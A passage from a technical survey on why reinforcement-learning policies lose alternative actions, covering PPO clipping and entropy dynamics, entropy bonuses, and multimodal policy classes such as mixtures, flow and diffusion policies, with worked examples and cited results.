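Drift between tied actions costs no reward. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, show that sampling can also eliminate the best action for good. They ask what would happen if the policy took the same action $a$ in every attempt, and how quickly the algorithm would then make that action certain. The *committal rate* is

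$$\kappa(a) = \sup\left\{\alpha \ge 0 : \limsup_{t\to\infty}\ t^{\alpha}\left[1-\pi_t(a)\right] < \infty\right\}$$

where $\pi_t(a)$ is the probability of the action after $t$ such attempts. If the probability of doing anything else shrinks as $1/t$, the committal rate is 1. If it shrinks as $1/t^2$, the rate is 2, and if it shrinks exponentially, the rate is infinite.

Their main theorem is that a committal rate above 1 for any inferior action leaves a positive chance that training never reaches the best policy. This is because the chance of taking action $a$ every time is the product of all the probabilities $\pi_t(a)$, which is above zero exactly when the remainders $1-\pi_t(a)$ have a finite sum. The policy is certain to try another action eventually if the remainders are $1/t$, whose sum is infinite, but it may never do so if they are $1/t^2$, whose sum is finite.

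The ordinary softmax gradient has a committal rate of 1. The natural policy gradient preserves the probability ratios between tied actions when the gradient is exact, but its committal rate is infinite when the gradient is estimated from samples.

Suppose going left earns a reward of 0.95 and going right earns 1, and the policy starts with a 50% chance of either. Each method estimates rewards from one attempt at a time, with no baseline and a step size of 0.4. The table shows what happens if the vehicle keeps going left.

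| | Natural gradient | Ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of left after 1 attempt | 68% | 59% |
| After 5 attempts | 93% | 79% |
| After 10 attempts | 99% | 88% |
| Chance that the first 10 attempts all go left | 17% | 4% |
| Chance that every attempt goes left, forever | 17% | 0% |

With the natural gradient, nearly all the risk of settling on the worse action comes in the first ten attempts. If the vehicle happens to go left in all of them, it will probably never learn that right is better.

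Mei and colleagues prove a trade-off between speed and reliability for a broad class of algorithms that have no outside information about which action is best. Such an algorithm either is certain to converge to the best action, but no faster than $1/t$, or converges faster with some chance of settling on the wrong action. They suggest running the fast method several times and keeping the best run, since the chance that all the runs fail shrinks exponentially with the number of runs. This recovers the reward, but the policy from the best run may still have only one action left.

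It is less clear how far this applies to PPO. Mei and colleagues regard PPO as a relative of the natural gradient and offer their theory as an explanation of why PPO's results vary so much between random seeds. But they don't settle how PPO's own components affect the result, and one of these, the learned baseline, matters a great deal. They show that the natural gradient is certain to reach the best action if the baseline lies between the best and second-best rewards, because every inferior action then counts as worse than expected. In the example, this range is between 0.95 and 1. A perfect value function for a policy that mixes left and right and never crashes would fall within it, but an error of a few hundredths could put the baseline outside.

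The theorem also assumes noise-free, positive rewards and a single best action. An algorithm that is certain to find the highest reward will eventually find a single best action, but it may never return to a lost alternative that is tied for best, because the other action earns the same reward.

### What a clip of 0.2 allows

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the incentives from an action's own samples in one batch end at the following points.

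| Old probability | If the action did better than expected | If it did worse |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.008 |
| 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| 0.90 | no limit | 0.72 |

If one batch can raise an action's probability by a factor of at most 1.2, a successful action at 60% can gain 12 percentage points, but an equally successful action at 1% can gain only 0.2. At that rate, growth from 1% to 50% takes about 22 batches if the policy tries the action in every batch. With 20 visits per batch and no change in batches where the policy doesn't try the action, it takes about 43 batches on average. If the action's probability has fallen to 1 in 10,000, the policy would take about 500 batches to try it once.

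The last row shows a case where the upper clip gives no protection. An action with a probability of 0.9 would have to rise to 1.08 to reach a ratio of 1.2, which is impossible. The upper clip never applies to an action that starts the update with a probability above about 0.83, so its successful samples keep pushing that probability towards 1 until the update ends.

The lower clip only partly protects an alternative. In a choice between left and right, it removes the incentive to push the probability of right below 0.8 times its old value, but only in the terms that come from attempts on the right. If attempts on the left raise the probability of left from 0.60 to 0.72, right falls from 0.40 to 0.28, which is 0.7 times its old value. Attempts on the right with a positive advantage counteract this fall, if the batch contains any.

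A single large step can also push the probability ratio past either clipping limit, as Hsu and colleagues pointed out, so clipping removes the incentive to exceed the limits but doesn't prevent it.

The clipping limits matter because PPO makes repeated passes over the same batch. Suppose left and right each have a probability of 40%, but through bad luck the estimated advantages are +0.02 for left and −0.02 for right. One small gradient step would hardly matter. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, many steps on the same batch can take left to 48% and right to 32%, because the gradient keeps pushing the probabilities apart until they reach the clipping limits. Those limits depend on the old probabilities and $\epsilon$, not on the strength of the evidence.

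Petrenko and colleagues report that repeated updates on the same data amplify entropy loss in language models, and that methods which use each batch only once usually keep more entropy. Those methods still lose some, so reuse speeds up the loss but is not its only cause.

### A bound on entropy, and why it offers little protection

Petrenko and colleagues also give a theorem on how far PPO can change the entropy of the policy in one batch:

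$$(1-\epsilon)\,H_{\text{old}} \;\le\; H_{\text{new}} \;\le\; (1+\epsilon)\,H_{\text{old}}$$

The upper half has a short proof. Entropy is the average of $-\log p_{\text{new}}$ under the new policy, and replacing $p_{\text{new}}$ inside the logarithm by any other distribution can only raise that average. Hence

$$H_{\text{new}} \le -\sum_a p_{\text{new}}(a)\log p_{\text{old}}(a) \le (1+\epsilon)\,H_{\text{old}}$$

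where the last step uses $p_{\text{new}}(a) \le (1+\epsilon)\,p_{\text{old}}(a)$. Swapping the two policies gives the lower half.

The proof requires every action's ratio to stay inside the clipping range, including actions missing from the batch. PPO does not enforce this, as the fall from 0.40 to 0.28 shows. So the theorem describes an idealised PPO with a hard limit on each action's ratio.

The bound rules out a collapse within one batch, but even that version could collapse early in training. If the entropy falls by 20% per batch, it drops from 1.05, its value at 40:40:20, to below 0.01 in 21 batches. At the default settings of Stable-Baselines3, a million steps of experience fill 488 batches.

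### Predicting whether entropy rises or falls

Whether an update raises or lowers entropy depends on which actions it favours. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) shows that when training raises the score of only one action, entropy rises if that action's probability is below $e^{-H}$ and falls if it is above. At 40:40:20, the threshold is 0.35, so rewarding left lowers entropy, whereas rewarding a drive into the obstacle would raise it.

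For an update that changes all the scores, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, derive the change from a covariance. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses the same relation for softmax policies:

$$\Delta H(s) \approx -\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\left(\log \pi(a\mid s),\ \Delta z(s,a)\right)$$

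Here $\Delta z(s,a)$ is the change in the action's score. If the scores of common actions rise relative to those of rare ones, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. When each action has its own score, the ordinary gradient gives $\Delta z = \eta\,\pi(a\mid s)\,A(s,a)$, where $\eta$ is the step size.

The formula alone cannot separate learning from a loss of alternatives. For the earlier policy at 45:35:20, the three scores change at rates of 0.09, 0.07 and −0.16. Their covariance with the log-probabilities is 0.028, so entropy falls at 0.028 per unit of time. To find out where the fall comes from, we can use an identity from Huang and colleagues, which splits entropy into parts:

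$$H = h(\rho) + \rho\,H^{+} + (1-\rho)\,H^{-}$$

Here $\rho$ is the probability of success, $h(\rho)$ is the entropy of the split between success and failure, and $H^{+}$ and $H^{-}$ are the entropies among successful and failed actions. In the example, the narrowing of the choice between left and right accounts for only 0.001 of the 0.028 drop in entropy, and the rest comes from crashing less often. A steep early drop in entropy may therefore come almost entirely from learning.

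Measurements mostly support the formula for language models. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance closely matched the measured change in entropy and stayed mostly positive throughout training. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* reports that the formula predicted the direction of the change in 42 of 44 intervals between saved checkpoints, with a median error of 12.7% in the size. The formula is an approximation for small, plain gradient steps, but most training software uses optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the steps and carry momentum from one to the next. It also does not cover Gaussian policies, which have no separate score for each action.

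Entropy can fall quickly. Cui and colleagues trained 11 language models from four families with three algorithms and no penalty for diverging from the original model. According to a June 2025 blog summary of their paper, after 200 gradient steps, about a twelfth of the training run, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gain in performance. Cui and colleagues fitted performance $R$ to entropy $H$ with the curve $R = -a e^{H} + b$, in which performance approaches a ceiling as entropy approaches zero. The identity above may partly explain this close relation. If wrong answers are more varied than right ones, as Huang and colleagues found on mathematics problems, then entropy falls whenever accuracy rises, even if the model loses none of its ways of reaching a right answer.

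### The two halves of the clip pull in opposite directions

Clipping changes entropy even when the rewards contain no information. In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained language models with random rewards and found that entropy fell with the usual clip of 0.2 on both sides.

A language model's action at each step is to choose a token, which is a piece of text. According to *CE-GPPO* (2025), the tokens outside the clipping range mostly have low probability. The upper clip keeps entropy down by stopping these rare tokens from becoming more common when they do well, while the lower clip keeps entropy up by stopping them from becoming even rarer when they do badly. The upper clip had the stronger effect when the two were set equally.

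Part of the imbalance may arise because equal percentage increases and decreases don't cancel out. An action that reaches the upper limit in one batch and the lower limit in the next ends at 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 times its original probability. Twenty such pairs leave it at 44% of that probability. An upper limit of 1.25 would cancel a lower limit of 0.8.

To test the effect under realistic conditions, Park and colleagues took saved checkpoints of a three-billion-parameter model trained on real rewards. They applied one update to each checkpoint, copied the result, and gave each copy a second update that differed only in which clips were active. In that second update, the lower clip raised entropy by about 0.0005 to 0.0006, and the upper clip lowered it by about 0.0015. These changes are small, but training repeats the update thousands of times.

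With real rewards, removing the upper clip slowed the fall in entropy but did not stop it. The reward signal also lowers entropy, as the covariance formula predicts.

The same bias probably does not affect a controller from the start of training, because Park and colleagues' proof requires one action to have nearly all the probability already. Before training, their language model gave its most likely token a probability of at least 90% in 78% of the states it visited, and this share of states rose to 92% after 360 steps. When they repeated the random-reward experiment with a model with random weights, entropy stayed constant to within 0.0001. They had to tighten the clip to 0.02 for this experiment, because at 0.2 it almost never took effect.

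A controller trained from scratch starts much more like the second model. With three actions, the proof applies only when the leading action has at least about 90% probability, even if the steps are very small. The bias may therefore appear only after the policy has mostly collapsed for other reasons, and it would then make recovery harder.

### Changing the clip range

DAPO, a variant of GRPO, raises the upper clipping limit to 0.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.2. An action with probability 0.01 can then reach 0.5 in 16 batches instead of 22, and one full increase followed by one full decrease leaves it 2.4% more probable instead of 4% less. Petrenko and colleagues found that these limits stabilised entropy in their language-model experiments.

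They also found that rounding log-probabilities to 16 bits, as many language-model programs do, can accidentally undo this benefit. The rounding biases the computed ratios upwards, so actions reach the upper limit too early and the lower limit too late. The effect is similar to setting the clip range the wrong way round. Controllers usually have networks small enough to train at 32-bit precision, so this problem is less likely to affect them.

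The lower clipping limit has at least as much influence as the upper one. According to *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), widening the lower limit to 0.28 should intensify the collapse by letting the probabilities of unsuccessful rare tokens fall faster, and narrowing it to 0.12 should protect those tokens. Results in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) are consistent with this. Entropy rose throughout training with a lower limit of 0.1 and dropped quickly to nearly zero at 0.2 or more. Performance on mathematics problems suffered in both cases and was best when entropy stayed in a stable range. Park and colleagues saw a similarly abrupt change, as entropy exploded at a lower limit of 0.1 but not at 0.15.

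Higher entropy does not necessarily raise the success rate per attempt. Park and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model three times with each setting and tested it on four sets of math problems.

| Clipping | Solved at least once in 32 attempts | Average success per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Both limits at 0.2 | 53.5% | 38.0% |
| No upper limit | 58.5% | 38.2% |
| No lower limit | 50.2% | 35.6% |

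Removing the upper limit helped the model solve more problems at least once, but hardly changed its average success rate. The increase in problems solved at least once overstates what the same change would do for control, because a vehicle in front of an obstacle usually gets one attempt, while a mathematics program can make 32 and keep the best.

Another drawback of a higher upper limit is that it applies to every action, so it also lets dominant actions keep gaining probability, as Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*. They instead make the limit depend on the action's current probability, with more room for rare actions and less for common ones. In their experiments, applying this to the upper limit steadily raised entropy, while applying it to the lower limit steadily reduced it. The reduction makes sense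 because a wider lower limit lets rare, unsuccessful actions disappear faster.

Cui and colleagues instead target the tokens that contribute most to the covariance. Their Clip-Cov method removes some of those tokens from the update, and their KL-Cov method penalises changes in the tokens' probabilities. verl's *Recipe*, a documentation page for a training library, gives average benchmark scores for a 32-billion-parameter model: 45.8 for ordinary GRPO, 47.2 with a higher upper clipping limit, 50.3 with Clip-Cov and 52.2 with KL-Cov. These scores show that controlling entropy can help the model learn to answer correctly, but they do not measure how many different solutions it kept.

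### When to add an entropy bonus

None of these clipping changes can help an action that is missing from the batch, because clipping only alters the terms for recorded actions. An entropy bonus can help because, for a categorical policy, the software calculates entropy from all the action probabilities in each visited state. The bonus therefore raises the score of a very rare action even if the policy did not try it. Stable-Baselines3 sets the bonus's weight to zero by default, which leaves no term in the objective to support untried actions.

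The bonus acts slowly on an action that is already rare, so its timing matters as well as its weight. In *Long-MDR*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to search for information over up to 75 rounds of tool use, and found that entropy could collapse while the reward was still well below its later level. They avoided a strong bonus at the start, reasoning that early training already explores a lot and extra randomness can interfere with learning from new successes. When they saw a sustained fall in entropy together with a plateau in reward, they returned to a checkpoint from before the collapse and continued with a stronger bonus and a lower learning rate.

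Returning to the checkpoint means the bonus does not have to rebuild probabilities that have almost vanished. The same procedure would work for a controller, but keeping alternatives would require a different trigger. A policy can lose the option of going right while its reward is still rising, so a trigger based on a reward plateau would come too late.

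## What single-peaked policies cannot represent, and whether richer ones keep their options

Entropy bonuses and wider clipping limits can protect an option only if the policy's output layer can express it. A short calculation shows how a Gaussian, which has only one peak, behaves when there are two good actions.

### One peak and two good actions

Let the action be a single number, with −1 for passing the obstacle on the left and +1 for passing it on the right. The reward has a smooth bump of width $s$ around each:

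$$r(a)=\exp\left(-\frac{(a-1)^2}{2s^2}\right)+\exp\left(-\frac{(a+1)^2}{2s^2}\right)$$

The policy has mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$. Averaging the reward over the policy's noise makes each bump lower and wider, so the expected reward is

$$J(\mu)=\frac{s}{\sqrt v}\left[\exp\left(-\frac{(\mu-1)^2}{2v}\right)+\exp\left(-\frac{(\mu+1)^2}{2v}\right)\right],\qquad v=s^2+\sigma^2$$

The slope of $J$ is zero where $\mu=\tanh(\mu/v)$. If $v$ is at least 1, the only solution is $\mu=0$, halfway between the two good actions. If $v$ is below 1, two equally good means appear, one on each side, and the midpoint becomes worse than the means near it. With bumps of width 0.3, the best mean depends on the spread as follows.

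| Spread $\sigma$ | Best mean | Average reward with noise | Reward of the mean action alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 on either side | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 on either side | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 on either side | 0.52 | 1.00 |

PPO typically starts with a mean of 0 and a spread of 1. At that spread, the best mean points straight at the obstacle, and the vehicle gets past only when the noise pushes it far enough to one side. Turning the noise off at that stage would give a reward of 0.01.

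PPO also learns the spread. While the mean stays at 0, the average reward is highest at $v=1$, the same value at which the midpoint stops being the best mean. A symmetric policy therefore narrows to a spread of about 0.95 and stays there until sampling noise moves its mean to one side. It can then keep narrowing until it is a thin peak over one bump.

An entropy bonus is meant to keep options open, but it can make this worse by holding the average action on the obstacle. It rewards a wider spread, so even a small bonus moves the balance point to where $v$ is above 1, making the midpoint a true local optimum. With a weight of 0.1, the spread at that optimum is 1.16. For very small weights, the optimum is so shallow that sampling noise will probably dislodge the policy.

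### Which peak a Gaussian finds

In 2020, Hsu and colleagues showed related failures on small artificial problems. In one, the reward had a lower peak at +1 and a higher peak at −2, and the policy started with mean 0 and spread 1. Standard PPO settled on the lower peak.

This happens because the starting distribution produces actions near +1 about 4.5 times as often as actions near −2. Actions near −2 are twice as far from the mean, so each pulls it twice as hard, but that only partly makes up for their rarity. If the two peaks are equally narrow, the better one at −2 has to be more than 2.2 times as high as the one at +1 before the mean starts to move towards it.

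A Beta distribution, which covers a bounded range and can start out almost flat, found the higher peak. But Hsu and colleagues kept both shape parameters at 1 or above, which limits the distribution to at most one peak, so their remedy helps the policy choose the better option but doesn't help it keep the other.

Another of their problems had a single reward region, between −1.0 and −0.8, with only random noise outside it. The Gaussian policy found the region and narrowed, but after about ten iterations it drifted away and the reward fell. An action at distance $d$ from the mean shifts the mean in proportion to $d/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the policy's standard deviation. For an action two standard deviations away, the shift is proportional to $2/\sigma$, which grows twentyfold as $\sigma$ shrinks from 1 to 0.05. A policy that has narrowed onto one option may therefore lose that option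 too, because a single unusual action can move it out of the rewarded region, and its narrow spread makes the region hard to find again.

Popular benchmarks had hidden these problems. Hsu and colleagues plotted the reward around the initial states of standard simulated robotics tasks and found that most had a single peak, which a Gaussian fits well.

### Listed actions and independent outputs

If a categorical policy that scores complete actions collapses to one action under PPO, the cause is training, although people often mistakenly blame the output layer.

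The remaining failure that Hsu and colleagues described is of this kind. The policy chose from 100 discrete actions, of which 50 earned nothing, 49 earned about 0.5, and one earned 1 on average. PPO with clipping got stuck on the mediocre actions in about half of the runs. Cutting the learning rate by a factor of 100 still left 15% of runs stuck, whereas replacing the clip with a KL penalty led to the best action in all 20 runs. The policy could represent the best action throughout, but early batches often did not include it, while clipped updates kept making the mediocre actions more probable.

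Listing complete actions soon becomes impractical when there are several controls. Six controls with 11 settings each have 1,771,561 combinations. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Discretizing Continuous Action Space with Unimodal Probability Distributions for On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual shortcut, which gives each control its own categorical distribution and multiplies them:

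$$\pi(a\mid s)=\prod_{i=1}^{m}\pi_i(a_i\mid s)$$

This needs only 66 outputs. Each control can still have several peaks, but the policy draws the controls independently, so it cannot coordinate them.

Suppose an aircraft can avoid a conflict by turning left and climbing or by turning right and descending, while the other two combinations fail. One output chooses the turn and another independently chooses the vertical movement. If each is split 50:50, each of the four combinations has a probability of 25%, and the aircraft fails to avoid the conflict half the time. Other splits give the following results.

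| Split of both outputs | Left and climb | Right and descend | Failing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 90:10 | 81% | 1% | 18% |
| 99:1 | 98.01% | 0.01% | 1.98% |

If the policy keeps the alternative at even 1% probability, it fails 18% of the time. A joint distribution over the four pairs could keep the alternative at 50% and never fail.

Independent outputs therefore change what the reward objective favours. With a joint list, any mixture of two tied actions earns the same reward. With independent outputs, mixing loses reward, so the objective itself favours giving up one pair even though the two are equally good. If $p$ is the probability of left and $q$ the probability of climb, then

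$$J=pq+(1-p)(1-q)$$

An exact 50:50 split is an unstable equilibrium. If both outputs lean the same way, even slightly, the lean grows exponentially at first. Under the softmax gradient flow used earlier, two outputs that both start at 51:49 reach 90:10 after about 20 units of time. The tied actions in the earlier joint softmax example took about 4,500 units to reach the same split, even though they started further from 50:50.

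A network can remove the restriction by choosing the controls in sequence. It would pick left or right first, then use probabilities for climbing and descending that depend on the direction chosen.

Allowing more peaks also has a drawback. Zhu and colleagues used the shape of a Poisson distribution to give each control's distribution a single peak, so that the settings next to the most probable one get the next-highest probabilities. Their analysis predicts less noise in the gradient estimates, and in simulated robotics tasks their policies learned faster and achieved higher rewards than unrestricted policies. The advantage was clearest on complex tasks such as controlling a humanoid. A designer who measures only reward may reasonably choose a policy with one peak.

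### Mixtures and hidden choices

For continuous actions, the most direct way to get several peaks is to add Gaussians together:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k(s)\,\mathcal N\left(a;\mu_k(s),\sigma_k^2(s)\right)$$

The software first picks a component with probability $w_k$ and then draws the action from it. In the two-bump problem, a mixture with components at −1 and +1 and spreads of 0.1 earns an average reward of 0.95, the same as a single Gaussian of that spread over either bump. If the weights come from a softmax, they behave like the probabilities of listed actions, so the reward does not favor keeping both components in use. Two components can also move onto the same bump.

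A mixture is also limited to a fixed number of modes, as Huang, Liang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reparameterized Policy Learning for Multimodal Trajectory Optimization*. They add that normalizing flows have trouble with separate modes, because they stretch a simple distribution through continuous, invertible transformations, which do not split a connected shape into pieces.

Their alternative draws a hidden variable $z$ at the start of each episode and feeds it to the policy at every step. One value of $z$ could mean "pass on the left" and another "pass on the right". Holding the value fixed lets the vehicle commit to one side, whereas a policy that chose again at each step might switch sides halfway.

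The network could learn to ignore $z$, and every value would then produce the same behaviour. To discourage this, Huang, Liang and colleagues train a second network to work out $z$ from the vehicle's path, and reward the policy when the second network succeeds. An entropy term in the objective also counteracts the tendency to use only one value of $z$.

Islam and Huber (2025), in *Categorical Policies*, instead use the state to draw several categorical variables at every step. Together these variables form a code, which a second network turns into the mean and spread of a Gaussian. Drawing a discrete value normally blocks the gradient, so the training software computes the gradient as if the draw had passed the probabilities through unchanged. Eight variables with eight classes each give about 16.8 million possible codes.

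That number covers all states combined, not the options in each state. The second network sees only the code and not the state, so the code must also carry all the information about where the robot is and how it is moving. A single variable with 64 classes limits the policy to 64 Gaussians across all states, which may be why that version learned nothing useful on either of the two tasks where Islam and Huber tried it.

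Islam and Huber's policies matched or outperformed a plain Gaussian policy on six simulated control tasks, with five random seeds each. They trained the policies inside a learned model of the environment rather than with PPO. They argue that such a policy could switch to powdered milk when an expected carton of liquid milk has run out. But the experiments measure reward, which cannot show whether the trained policies kept a second way of doing anything.

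### Flow and diffusion policies

A flow policy starts from a random draw of Gaussian noise and moves it in small steps until it becomes an action. A network sets the velocity at each step:

$$\frac{da_t}{dt}=b_\theta(a_t,t,s),\qquad a_0=z$$

Here $t$ runs from 0 to 1 within a single decision, and $z$ is the starting noise. If the network maps negative $z$ to −1 and positive $z$ to +1, the policy has two sharp peaks. The designer does not have to choose the number of peaks beforehand. A *diffusion policy* also produces an action by removing noise in steps, and the two kinds of policy are similar enough to treat together.

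Engineers usually train these policies to imitate demonstrations. Training mixes a demonstrated action $a$ with noise $z$ to get $x_t=ta+(1-t)z$, and the network learns to predict the direction $a-z$ from the mixture. PPO cannot use such a policy directly because it needs the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, and these probabilities are very slow to calculate for a flow.

McAllister, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Flow Matching Policy Gradients*, replace the ratio with

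$$\hat\rho=\exp\left(\ell_{\text{old}}(a)-\ell_{\text{new}}(a)\right)$$

where $\ell(a)$ is the network's average prediction error when the target is action $a$. A smaller error means that the flow leads more strongly towards that action, so the difference in errors stands in for the change in log-probability. The rest of PPO, including the clip, stays the same.

The first test of the method used a 25-by-25 grid with goals at the top and bottom. At a point where both goals were equally attractive, the policy's actions formed two clusters, and runs from the same starting point reached different goals. Gaussian PPO also reached the goals, but consistently went to the nearest one. The evidence, which consists of plots of sampled actions and paths, shows that a policy trained from scratch on reward can learn two peaks in its action distribution, but not how reliably it keeps them.

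The flow policy beat both Gaussian PPO and an earlier diffusion method on eight of ten standard control tasks. McAllister and colleagues also trained a simulated humanoid to copy recorded human movements, and varied how much of the target pose the policy was given.

| Visible targets | Gaussian PPO success | Flow policy success |
|---|---|---|
| All joints | 98.7% | 96.4% |
| Pelvis and hands | 46.5% | 70.6% |
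| Pelvis only | 29.8% | 54.3% |

The flow policy had a large advantage when the target left most of the body unspecified, so many movements could satisfy it. An action distribution with several peaks may have helped, but other explanations also fit the success rates.

One rival explanation is that joints have to move together. Yi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Policy Gradients for Robot Control*, improved the method and drew 10,000 actions from a walking policy in a single state. The joints' movements were almost uncorrelated before training but had clear patterns afterward, including negative correlations between the left and right hips. Standard Gaussian PPO cannot produce such patterns because its noise is independent for each joint. However, a single-peaked policy with correlated noise could produce them, so they are not evidence of a second mode.

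Yi and colleagues also found that a flow policy can collapse in the usual way. A humanoid walking policy trained with PPO's standard clipping reached its best return while its action distribution was fairly broad. The distribution then narrowed sharply for many joints as the return fell.

They changed how the update treats actions that did worse than expected. The replacement objective is highest at the lower limit, so it pulls back a ratio that has fallen below it, which PPO's clip does not do. With this change, the walking policies kept a broad distribution and earned higher, more consistent returns.

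The same change worsened performance in manipulation. On a simulated lifting task that rewarded only success, the final success rate was 7% with the new objective and 73% with the ordinary clip. When partial progress was also rewarded, the rates were 28% and 81%, and the robot often grasped the object and hovered to collect the partial reward. Preserving spread helped when the reward closely matched the task, but here it also preserved poor behaviour.

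A flow policy with several peaks may not use them in operation. For motion tracking on a physical humanoid, Yi and colleagues started every action from zero noise instead of a random draw, so the action was a fixed function of the state, as it is when a Gaussian policy uses only its mean. In simulation, a tuned Gaussian PPO policy got higher motion-tracking returns than the flow policy.

### Collapse without a reward

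Flow and diffusion policies became popular in robotics partly because engineers expected them to reproduce every strategy in their demonstrations. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) tested this on common benchmarks in *Much Ado About Noising*. In Push-T, a robot pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. The researchers chose a state on the block's axis of symmetry, where going left and going right are equivalent, and drew many actions from a trained flow policy. All of them went to the same side. Actions drawn at deliberately ambiguous states in two other tasks also formed a single cluster.

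They then replaced the random draw with the average of 64 actions. If the policy had been split between going left and going right, the average would usually have pointed between them and failed. On Push-T, success was 0.97 with random draws and 0.95 with averages. On Tool-Hang, which needs precise insertion, it was 0.80 with random draws and 0.76 with averages. These results rule out frequent choices between incompatible actions, but the test can miss a second mode that appears only in rare states or whose average with the first also works.

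Ordinary regression networks, which output one action per state, performed about as well as flow policies on most of the 28 benchmarks when both used the same architecture. On Tool-Hang, the flow policy still did better even when Pan and colleagues replaced the human demonstrations with those of a deterministic policy. A flow policy's high success is therefore poor evidence that it has learned several options.

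Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, removed any bias towards one side in the human demonstrations. They set up Push-T so that clockwise and counterclockwise pushing were equally good, and paired every demonstration in each training batch with its mirror image. They trained ten diffusion policies from different random seeds and ran each 50 times.

All ten policies settled mainly on one direction, which accounted for 97.6% of runs on average, and eight never used the other. The dominant direction varied by seed, so the task itself did not favour one side. The training used no reward and exactly balanced batches, so neither the reward objective nor PPO's sampling and clipping can explain the collapse.

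Zhang and colleagues traced the collapse to the trained denoising network. They calculated an ideal denoiser directly from the demonstrations and ran it through the same sampling steps, and it produced both directions about equally often. From 256 noise samples, its outputs matched 174 different demonstrated action sequences, compared with an average of 2.6 for the trained networks.

The two-action example shows why the task is hard for a network. If the demonstrated actions are −1 and +1, the best estimate of the clean action from a noisy value $x$ is

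$$\mathbb E[a\mid x,t]=\tanh\left(\frac{t\,x}{(1-t)^2}\right)$$

At $x=0.3$, the estimate is 0.09 when $t=0.2$, 0.54 when $t=0.5$ and almost exactly 1 when $t=0.8$. Early in the process, the correct estimate is close to the average of left and right. As the noise falls, the network's estimate has to move from that average to one side. If the network learns too weak a change, a small bias towards one side can send nearly every sample there.

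This matches Zhang and colleagues' measurements. They moved the noisy input along the line between the two directions, at the noise level where the directions begin to separate. The ideal denoiser's prediction changed by 4.29 units and the trained network's by 0.24.

Their remedy matches the actions and noise samples in each training batch to minimize the total distance between pairs, whereas ordinary training pairs them at random. Similar actions then tend to start from similar noise, and the network has less averaging to undo. The table gives the share of runs that used the rarest mode, along with the task score. The score is the area of the target covered for Push-T and the success rate for the other tasks.

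| Task | Modes | Rarest mode, ordinary | Rarest mode, matched | Score, ordinary | Score, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 2 | 2.4% | 35.0% | 95.2% | 95.4% |
| Stack Blocks | 2 | 3.3% | 20.0% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| Place Bread | 2 | 4.4% | 33.3% | 100% | 97.8% |
| Place Shoe | 4 | 0% | 16.0% | 100% | 93.3% |
| Rotate QR Code | 4 | 0% | 11.1% | 86.7% | 73.3% |

The network architecture was the same in both conditions, so it could represent the missing modes all along. As with entropy bonuses, preventing the loss of modes worked better than repairing it. On Push-T, the policy took the dominant direction in 65% of runs when matching began at epoch 50 and in 77% when it began at epoch 100.

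Training explicitly for variety does not guarantee it either. Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, build objects step by step and learn to produce each one with a probability proportional to its reward, so objects with equal reward should appear equally often. But *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* (Malek, Sharma and Lahlou, 2025) shows that these networks can get stuck on the objects they find early.

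Their simplest example is a chain of 100 steps. At each position the agent either stops or moves on. Stopping at either end earns a reward of 101, and stopping anywhere in between earns 1. An agent that initially moves on half the time has a chance of $0.5^{100}$, about 1 in $10^{30}$, of reaching the far end. It quickly learns to stop at the start, which makes longer journeys even rarer. The agent found the far reward only after about 190,000 attempts. Strictly, the network failed to find a mode rather than losing one, but the resulting policy lacks that option either way.

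Malek and colleagues add a second agent that earns extra reward for attempts where the main network's error is high. The main network then trains on these attempts. On a difficult sequence-generation task, this method found more than 40 times as many distinct valid solutions as the comparison methods. The output layer was the same, and the improvement came from better exploration.

A policy with a single-peaked output cannot represent a second peak, and a richer output only makes one possible. Whether a second peak appears and persists depends on the objective, the attempts or demonstrations in the data, and how well the network learns from them, so finding out requires examining the trained policy.

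### Measuring the modes that remain

Counting peaks in the action distribution is impractical for a flow or diffusion policy, because the network does not provide the probability of an action in a usable form. Longhini, Emukpere and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies*, propose a measure that needs no such probability. They leave the original policy unchanged and train a small steering network that chooses its starting noise according to a code $z$. A classifier then tries to identify the code from the states that the robot visits. The result is a lower bound on the mutual information between code and state:

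$$I(Z;S)\ \ge\ \mathbb E\left[\log q(z\mid s)-\log p(z)\right]$$

Here $q$ is the probability the classifier gives to the correct code, and $p$ is how often the software draws that code. With two equally common codes, the bound is $\log 2$, or about 0.69, if the classifier always identifies the code correctly, and zero if it can only guess. Exponentiating these values gives 2 and 1, which can be read like the effective number of modes.

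The measure uses states rather than actions because different actions can have the same effect. A robot arm with spare joints can bend its elbow in several ways while its hand follows one path, and a policy that varies only the elbow has no alternative if something blocks that path.

Longhini and colleagues also add this quantity to the reward when they fine-tune diffusion policies with PPO, because ordinary fine-tuning often leaves only one behaviour. They first train the steering network on the variety term alone, then introduce the task reward, so that the reward cannot eliminate modes before the network finds them. In their robot experiments, the resulting policies succeeded at least as often as those from standard fine-tuning and kept more behaviours.

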